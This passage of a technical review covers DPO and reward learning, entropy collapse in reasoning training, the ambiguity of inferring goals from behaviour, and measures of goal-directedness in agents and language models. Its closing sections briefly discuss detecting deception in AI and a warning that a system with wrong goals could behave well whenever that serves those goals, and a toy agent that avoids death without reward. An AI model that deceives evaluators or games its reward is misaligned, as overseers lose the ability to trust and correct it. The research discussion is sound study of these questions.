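2. Subtract the reward of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. Both answer the same prompt, so α log Z cancels.
3. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes σ(α log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − α log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))).
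4. Adjust π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The model doesn't have to generate any answers during training, and the developer never computes Z. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the result as maximum likelihood estimation in which the policy's log-ratios replace reward differences.

Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.2 under the reference, and training raises the first, preferred answer to 0.3 and lowers the second to 0.1. The ratios to the reference are then 1.5 and 0.5, and the difference between their logarithms is log 3. At α = 1, this difference implies that 75 per cent of people prefer the first answer, but at α = 0.1 it implies only about 53 per cent. If the true figure is 75 per cent, training at α = 0.1 has to raise the odds of the first answer over the second from 1 to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

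Updates are larger when the model is more wrong about the pair. The size of each update is proportional to the probability that the model implies for the opposite choice, which is 0.25 in the example at α = 1 and 0.47 at α = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

They also prove that DPO doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express, as long as the policy can be any distribution. Every reward function can be written as α log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, and this constant affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

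In the main test, models summarised Reddit posts and GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO 57 per cent, each at its best sampling temperature. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with human summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

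These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the comparison depends on how well the researchers ran PPO. For dialogue, they tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it perform better than Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model without fine-tuning.

### Rewards for single tokens

DPO treats a whole answer as one choice, although the model writes it token by token. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues show that α times each token's log-ratio is also a valid reward, because these token rewards, summed over an answer, imply the same preferences. They examined the token rewards in a model with 2.8 billion parameters they had trained to summarise Reddit posts.

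In one post, a job applicant had received an offer of 38k. The researchers changed a correct summary so that the offer was 250k and the job was a management position. The token rewards changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the people who provided the training data had only compared whole summaries. This is encouraging evidence of *credit assignment*, but the researchers inspected only a few examples by eye. The log-ratio is also a kind of soft advantage, so a low value marks the token where the answer's prospects fell, which may come before the mistake itself.

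By the same result, the probabilities of a perfectly trained model already combine the reward with the penalty, so searching for probable answers is also a way to search for good ones. *Beam search* does this by keeping several of the most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. Keeping five improved the win rate by 10 to 15 points on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the win rate fell and the summaries became far too long. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as *over-optimisation*, in which a wider search finds answers that score too highly under the learned reward.

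DPO can also make preferred answers less likely. Its loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so in the example above the preferred answer could fall from 0.2 to 0.15 and the other from 0.2 to 0.05. The implied preference at α = 1 would still be 75 per cent. The 0.2 of probability that the two answers lost would go to answers that nobody had compared.

Rafailov and colleagues explain why DPO should commonly lower the probability of the preferred answers. For answers drawn from the reference model π₀, the average of log(π/π₀) equals −KL(π₀‖π), which is negative whenever the trained model π differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred answers first. If it fits them well, those answers are typical draws from the reference, so their log-probability must fall on average. When the researchers skipped that fine-tuning, they saw no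 clear downward trend. The probabilities can therefore fall even when DPO is implemented correctly, but the fall means that DPO can shift probability towards text that no one has checked.

### Is it better to learn a reward first?

If rewards and policies are interchangeable, developers should get the same policy whether they fit a reward model first or train the policy directly on people's comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this for cases where the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum each time. With a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the model can represent that optimum. A reward model can't add information about people's preferences beyond what the comparisons already contain.

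In practice, two-stage training often works better than one-stage training. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues used the DPO algorithm for both. In the one-stage version, the model trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. In the two-stage version, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 of the language model's summaries for each prompt, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o judged the results, and the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap was similar when they used only a fraction of the comparisons.

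They then tested several possible explanations. Adding samples for more prompts nearly tripled the data but barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples didn't simply make the optimisation easier. A second stage still improved the DPO policy when all the data came from one model, which suggests that the advantage didn't come from training reward models on more varied text. The type of penalty couldn't explain the gap either, because both versions used the same one.

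However, reward models that gave a single score to a whole summary predicted held-out preferences better than ones that added up token log-probabilities, even with the same data and starting network.

Swamy and colleagues think this happens because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. For example, someone can check a path through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but choosing the path requires knowing the right direction at every square. Two-stage training can learn the simple check from the data and leave the moves to reinforcement learning. DPO has to learn the moves from the data too, because the policy's log-probabilities include the consequences of each token. It may therefore need much more data, even though the reward function and the policy are equivalent.

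If this explanation is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than writing. The researchers tried two such tasks. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the second stage improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the second, they replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. A judge has to know the reference summary to compute this score, and a writer who knew it could just copy it. The second stage gave no improvement on this task.

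Both predictions were correct, but neither test isolates the cause. For example, two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. The main experiments also covered only one task, used fairly small models, and relied mostly on a language model as judge.

Similar questions arise in inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are demonstrations instead of comparisons. The SPIN method treats the human's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of SPIN makes the same average update as ordinary fine-tuning on the human answers. The model's own answers contribute nothing on average, because raising the log-probability of each answer in proportion to how often the model writes it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They cite other work in which learning a reward from demonstrations and then optimising it did help,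 and they see this as further support for their explanation.

### Disputes about the explanation

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* challenges the idea that reward models built from log-probabilities score responses poorly because they must also learn to generate them. It tests this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training, the log-probability model ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model, but it never generated a correct cycle.

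It could do this because a ranking depends on ratios. At α = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 requires relative probability to increase only by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If a correct cycle starts with a probability of one in a trillion, the model can learn to recognise it and still almost never write it.

The researchers instead attribute this to sensitivity to exact wording. They compared the two kinds of reward model using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models were more robust when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but the log-probability models did about as well or better on mathematics and code.

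This weakens one explanation for why DPO's implied rewards rank answers poorly. It doesn't settle the argument about training, because DPO is meant to produce a model that writes good answers, and in this experiment the model failed completely at writing them. Reinforcement learning would probably have failed too, since a model that never writes a correct cycle is never rewarded for one.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that both models can express the right answer. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the outcome depends on which model is too limited:

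| | Policy model can express the best policy | Policy model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can express the true reward | Both methods are equally good | Two-stage training is at least as good |
| Reward model is too limited | DPO is at least as good | Either may be better |

They tested these cases with a 774-million-parameter language model, limiting a model by keeping some of its layers fixed during training. The results matched the table. They also offer a statistical version of the argument by Swamy and colleagues. A reward may depend on only a few features of an answer, but a token's Q-value also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, which can involve many more features.

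For a simple task with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues prove that if 10 of 1,000 features matter, the error in the learned reward scales with about 69/n for a reward model and 1,000/n for DPO, where n is the number of comparisons. However, the first rate applies to an estimator that is hard to compute. The error bound for a practical estimator shrinks only as 1/√n, so it doesn't establish the same advantage. Their experiments provide more direct evidence, with ordinary reward learning outperforming the rewards implied by DPO as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

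When a policy is limited, DPO can even move it in the wrong direction. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, with three answers whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and makes the answers' probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the first answer's probability therefore always lowers the second's.

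If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO learns that the first is better than the third and raises θ. At α = 10, the results are approximately:

| | Answer worth 2 | Answer worth 3 | Answer worth 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.97 |
| Two-stage training | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.02 |

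Even with any number of accurate comparisons, DPO makes the best answer the least likely. Two-stage training learns all three rewards before adjusting the policy's one degree of freedom. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO would set θ to about −0.04 and also improve on the reference. DPO's result therefore depends on which pairs people compared, even when their preferences stay the same. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to DPO to correct for this, and report that their version matches held-out preferences better than ordinary DPO.

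### Dropping the reference policy

*Simple preference optimisation* (SimPO), from 2024, doesn't use a reference model. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* derives the core of SimPO from the objective of reward plus entropy, following the same steps as for DPO but with log π in place of log(π/π₀). The averaging and the margin are practical additions that don't follow from this derivation. Without the averaging, the method tends to exploit the length of answers.

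SimPO works well on fixed sets of comparisons, so the researchers tried the same objective in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers. They used Reddit summaries and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, every model trained with an entropy bonus soon over-optimised, whatever the size of the bonus.

Lower learning rates helped the smallest and largest models. But the smallest did about as well without an entropy bonus, so its stability didn't depend on the bonus. The mid-sized model never beat its starting point, even at one-twentieth of the original learning rate.

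The KL penalty and the entropy bonus have opposite effects when a model drifts into strange text. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −50 under the current model and −500 under the reference. The KL penalty subtracts 450α from its reward, which pushes the model back toward the reference. An entropy bonus, before averaging over tokens, adds 50α. A plain entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, which puts nearly all its probability on gibberish.

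To check whether entropy was responsible, the researchers reversed the sign of the entropy term so that it rewarded low entropy. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model but not in the middle one, so the entropy term seems to be one cause of the problem but not the only one. They trained each configuration only once, and their attempt to use a second dataset failed because they couldn't reproduce the DPO baselines.

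The reference model may matter less when the comparisons are fixed. During DPO training of the smallest model, the reference model's log-ratio between preferred and rejected answers stayed within a narrow range, so SimPO's fixed margin could have much the same effect.

### Training reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long solution before answering. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were trained with reinforcement learning on their own samples. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer, so the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, without needing a Bradley-Terry model.

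The closed-form optimum still applies if the developer keeps a KL penalty. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only A and B are correct. The optimum multiplies the odds of A and B against C by exp(1/α) but keeps A five-thirds as likely as B, because both have the same reward.

Without a penalty or an entropy bonus, any policy that never gives C is optimal, and the training algorithm determines which one the model approaches. A simple policy gradient raises each answer's score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The average reward at the start is 0.8, so A's score rises by 0.10 and B's by 0.06 for a step of size 1. A pulls ahead even though it is no better than B:

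| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (incorrect) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Optimum with a KL penalty, α = 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| No penalty, when C has fallen to 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| No penalty, much later | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 0.24 |

This is a small case of *entropy collapse*. In a large model, entropy collapse makes repeated attempts at a problem nearly identical, so the model stops discovering new solutions. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Ganqu Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell steeply early in training. Test performance rose predictably as entropy fell, so improvement stalled once little entropy was left. They attribute the fall to the same cause as in the table, which is that training strengthens choices that are both already likely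 and better than average.

Methods published in 2025 differ on whether to include the KL penalty. The training objective in DeepSeek's R1 report includes it. DAPO, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes it on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. DAPO also relaxes the limit on how quickly unlikely tokens can gain probability, in order to slow the loss of entropy. In contrast, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* cites a 2025 paper by Shivam Agarwal and colleagues in which minimising entropy was an effective reward for reasoning. Companies seldom publish the full objectives used to train their strongest closed models, so it is unclear which approach is most common in 2026.

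Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. Training can then apply the exponential reweighting again. If each round reached its optimum, two rounds at temperature α would give the same result as one round at α/2 with the original reference. Someone who didn't know about the replacement and inferred rewards from the final model, using α and the original reference, would overestimate the differences in reward by a factor of two.

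Without a penalty, the inverse formula no longer recovers the reward the developer used. Applied to the third row of the table, with the starting model as the reference, it gives A a reward about 0.79α higher than B's, although both earned exactly 1. The calculation still produces a reward function under which the trained model would be optimal at temperature α, but part of that function comes from A's higher probability before training.

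## Does a fitted reward show that a system has a goal?

Suppose a radioactive atom has a 1 per cent chance of decaying each second. If we call "decay" and "stay" its actions and set α = 1, we can give decaying a reward of log 0.01, or −4.6, and staying a reward of log 0.99, or −0.01. The atom then counts as a soft-optimal agent with a higher reward for staying than for decaying, but we would not conclude from this that it wants to stay intact.

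As earlier sections showed, the same construction works for every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, including any language model's. A fitting reward would exist whether or not the system had a goal, so its existence is no evidence of one. The reward doesn't help us predict anything either, because we needed the atom's probabilities to write it down, and the softmax only gives them back. A system that always takes the same action in a given state is no harder to fit, since a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other makes its behaviour optimal in the ordinary sense.

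How much this matters depends on what we mean by having a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts two philosophers' answers. For Daniel Dennett, a system has goals and beliefs if attributing them lets us reliably predict what it does. For Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are real representations inside the system that cause its actions. The atom fails both tests, but another system might pass only Dennett's.

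### Reward or irrationality?

The trick above assumes that the agent chooses by softmax. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption, which makes the problem worse. It describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and has to work out which planner and reward function produced that policy.

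Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what the man does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the man does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the man does, 0 for anything else |
| Pursues the reward, but overestimates small chances | Gaining money |
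| The same planner, but pursuing the opposite of the reward | Losing money |

Watching the man in a second environment could remove some of the ambiguity described in earlier sections, but not this one, because all the pairs give the same behaviour as each other in every environment. The last two rows have a counterpart in the softmax, where rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at α = 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of −2, −1 and 0 at α = −1.

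This is a serious problem for anyone building a machine to help the man. Suppose the machine must press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1 to him. If it presses the left button, he might lose 2 compared with the right button, which is the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, without knowing the reward, no policy can guarantee an expected loss below half of the largest possible loss.

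The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the man's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs need only a few lines more than the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. The fifth pair adds only two minus signs to the fourth.

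They then argue that a sensible pair, like the fourth, is more complex because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and individuals change their minds, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine which choices are mistakes.

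### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

The claim that sensible pairs are more complex is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A sensible pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour. If people pursue what they want through an imperfect planner, running that planner on those wants could be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The first three pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

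The argument also seems to count against using simplicity as a guide in physics, because we could replace the laws of physics with a list of everything that happens and the law "follow the list". Yet simplicity still seems to be a good guide there.

A defender can answer that a sensible pair also specifies which choices are mistakes, which takes extra information if the policy doesn't determine them. The brain may also not be divided into a planner and a reward, in which case the shortest program for a person's behaviour wouldn't be divided that way either. Neither side can check its claims, because nobody has such a program.

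The pair with the opposite reward is harder to rule out. Negating both parts of either of the last two pairs gives the other, so a simplicity rule will favour whichever is shorter in the chosen programming language. A difference of 10 bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter pair, but its reward may still have the wrong sign.

We can also accept the result and add the missing assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning *normative assumptions*. They point out that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants. Assuming a softmax with a positive temperature rules out planners that ignore the reward or pursue its opposite. This leaves the second row of the table, with the log-probability as the reward.

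Looking inside the agent might help too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same call, but the programs that compute it are different. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad. Reading the program would show which reward she has, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that.

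### What would give the claim content?

If we assume a softmax, a claim about a system's goal can still say something that its log-probabilities don't.

A fitted reward may be evidence of a goal if it is simpler than the policy. In a maze of 100 squares with four moves in each, a policy contains 300 free probabilities. If a temperature and a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere reproduce all of them, they describe the policy much more briefly. The log-probability reward would still need 300 numbers. Simplicity is a better guide here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because we can't move the complexity into the planner.

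*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) restricts the reward to computer code. A language model proposes programs in an evolutionary search for one that explains an expert's recorded behaviour. The method learned accurate rewards in the simulated grid world BabyAI and in AndroidWorld. People can read the resulting program, which makes the proposed goal easier to test, but the expert need not contain anything resembling that code.

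A second test is whether the reward predicts behavior after the environment changes. If someone moves the exit of the maze, a reward for reaching the exit predicts new routes, while a reward equal to the log-probabilities of the actions predicts the old turns.

A wrong prediction doesn't always mean that the inferred goal is wrong, because the system may have false beliefs. A mouse that runs to the old exit may still want to leave but not know that the exit has moved. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore studies what an AI might do in a changed environment when the observer is unsure how the AI models the world.

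It also helps to restrict the rewards before looking at the behaviour, because a fit is informative when it could have failed. For example, no reward that depends only on the state could explain the earlier two-state agent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict a system's behavior if we suppose that it pursues a particular goal instead of acting at random.

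Their first example is a mouse that can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Propose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the highest-entropy policy that achieves it. These are the softmax policies at every possible temperature.
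3. Choose the one that gives the mouse's actual behaviour the highest average log-probability. Here α is about 1.44, which makes the mouse approach the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log-probability is −0.50.
4. Subtract the average log-probability under random choice, which is log ½, or −0.69. The score is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. We can read the score as the average strength of the evidence that the mouse has a goal rather than moving at random. After ten independent choices, a score of 0.19 per choice typically favours the goal by about 7 to 1.

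The choice of utility matters when there are more than two options. Our usual softmax agent picks A, B and C with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its score is 0.27 for the utilities 2, 1 and 0, but only 0.02 for a utility that gives A and C the same value and B a different one. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the calculation tries every temperature. The score is always zero if the utility depends only on outcomes that the system can't affect.

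When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. If utility could depend on the mouse's actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, so they define utility only on outcomes, such as the mouse's position.

### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They scored each policy against the environment's own reward, then used a neural network to search for any reward function over states that predicted the policy better.

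| Policy | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random move 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random move 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random move 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

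Scores fell as the policies became more random. They also mostly fell as the researchers added goal squares, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best reward found stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts this better than a reward for all of them. The search can miss the best reward, which is presumably why its score is the lower of the two in the first row.

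An agent that moved at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the environment's reward. This is probably partly because a softmax agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, while this agent's random moves were as likely to take it towards the cliff as in any other direction. A system can therefore score low even if it pursues the proposed goal most of the time, because its errors differ from those of a softmax agent.

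### What the score cannot tell

The score is the same whether a system pursues an outcome or avoids it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the calculation allows negative temperatures. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could give such a mouse a negative score, but this requires assuming that it isn't pursuing cheese with a backwards planner, the possibility Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

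The score also can't always distinguish an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's choices affect whether it gets the cheese only by affecting whether it reaches a certain door, the mouse must score at least as high for the door as for the cheese. This helps detect long-term goals, since an agent with plans for next week will also seem to have goals for tomorrow, but it doesn't reveal which of the two the agent cares about.

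The result also depends on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure, and on where the system spends its time. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. Computing the score requires running other policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that no such measure can be objective. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. We could test some of these by offering it yellow plastic, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. They conclude that the score measures how well a model fits a system and doesn't reveal a property of the system. Someone who shares Dennett's view could accept most of this, since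 on that view a goal is part of a useful description. The objection is stronger against anyone who thinks the score detects something inside the mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard are just as sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that a system can implement the same goal in many ways, so there may be no common sign of it. The experiment is only weak evidence about larger systems. The networks classified artificial data points, and a method that fails on raw weights might work on a network's activity as it makes a decision.

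### Behaviour without a reward

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reverse the usual relation between reward and exploration. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent tries to take as wide a variety of future paths as possible. It eats only as a means to this, because starvation would end its paths.

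In its simplest form, the agent maximises discounted future action entropy and gets no other reward. The soft Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = α log Σ exp(γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)/α)

This is enough to make an agent protect itself. Suppose an agent on a ledge can step off and die, or step back into a room where it will always have nine actions. Death leaves it with a single "action" forever, so death has a value of zero. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the room has a value of log 9/(1 − 0.9), or about 22. The agent steps off with a probability of about 3 in a billion, although nothing rewards it for staying alive. A fuller version adds a reward proportional to the entropy of the next state, so the agent also values unpredictable changes of state.

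Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated several such agents:

- In a building with four rooms and a food source in each, the agent explored all the rooms but headed straight for food when its energy was low. A random walker starved before it had seen much of the building.
- A mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.
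- A cart with a pole balanced on it swung the pole from side to side, as if dancing. A cart rewarded for keeping the pole within the same limits held it nearly upright.
- An agent that could open a fence for a pet left it open about half of the time if it valued only its own actions, and almost always if it gave equal weight to changes of state, which included the pet's movements.
- A four-legged robot, trained by soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero, learned to walk, jump and spin.

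Someone who watched the hungry agent go straight to the food would probably infer a reward for food, but the agent's program contains no such reward. A fitted reward can therefore predict behavior well and still be wrong about the mechanism. Changing the environment might expose the error, because if the agent got its energy some other way, it should no longer go straight to the food.

However, the simulations don't show that behaviour in general aims at variety rather than reward. The reward-seeking agents took the best action except for occasional random moves, so their behaviour was bound to be less varied than that of agents that value entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also chose which states counted as death, and these choices account for much of the apparently purposeful behaviour.

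The claim that the agent has no reward also depends partly on how its objective is written. As an earlier section showed, an entropy bonus equals a penalty for departing from uniform choice plus α times the logarithm of the number of actions. With nine actions available at every step while it is alive, the occupancy agent at α = 1 behaves exactly like an agent that receives a reward of log 9, about 2.2, for every step it survives, minus the same penalty. Survival is a means in the first description and the goal in the second, and the agent's choices cannot be evidence for one over the other.

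### Goals in language models

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little, because the text consists of the model's own actions. The reward implied by its token probabilities has this problem. A more informative test would measure goal-directedness towards an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a program the model wrote works.

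*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. It first measures how well a model performs the parts of a task, then compares its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should allow. For example, if a model succeeds at each of two independent steps 90 per cent of the time, it should complete both 81 per cent of the time. If it manages only 60 per cent, the shortfall counts as a failure to use its abilities, although it could have other causes, such as difficulty in combining the steps. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed by this standard. These were early 2025 models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

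Other researchers fit rewards to the behaviour of trained models. *IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after training on human preferences. It mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the original, then trains a reward model to pick out the trained model's answer. This gives high rewards to answers that training made more likely. Many rewards would fit, so *IR³* aims only for one that explains the change in behaviour and shows which features of the answers drove it. *Learning from Failures* (2025) gives extra attention to pairs of answers that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or can barely separate, and claims that this reduces the ambiguity and recovers the incentives used in training more accurately. Even a perfect reconstruction of those incentives would describe what training rewarded, which may differ from any goal the model has now.

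Armstrong and Mindermann's problem reappears when researchers try to tell whether a model is deceiving someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour whether it believes that anyone is guarding the food. We are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two explain the same behaviour.

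*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests the agent's behaviour and also examines the model's internal representations. The tests change the environment and add further goals to see whether the agent's apparent goal still predicts what it does. The paper warns that behaviour alone may not be enough, because a system with the wrong goals could behave well whenever doing so served those goals.

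Evidence from inside a model also depends on the form researchers expect a goal to take. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* looks for an internal state that corresponds to pursuing a goal, and examines how a model maintains a goal as it writes. It finds evidence that models repeatedly work out the goal from the text so far instead of carrying the same representation forward. Researchers who looked only for a goal stored in one place could miss it.
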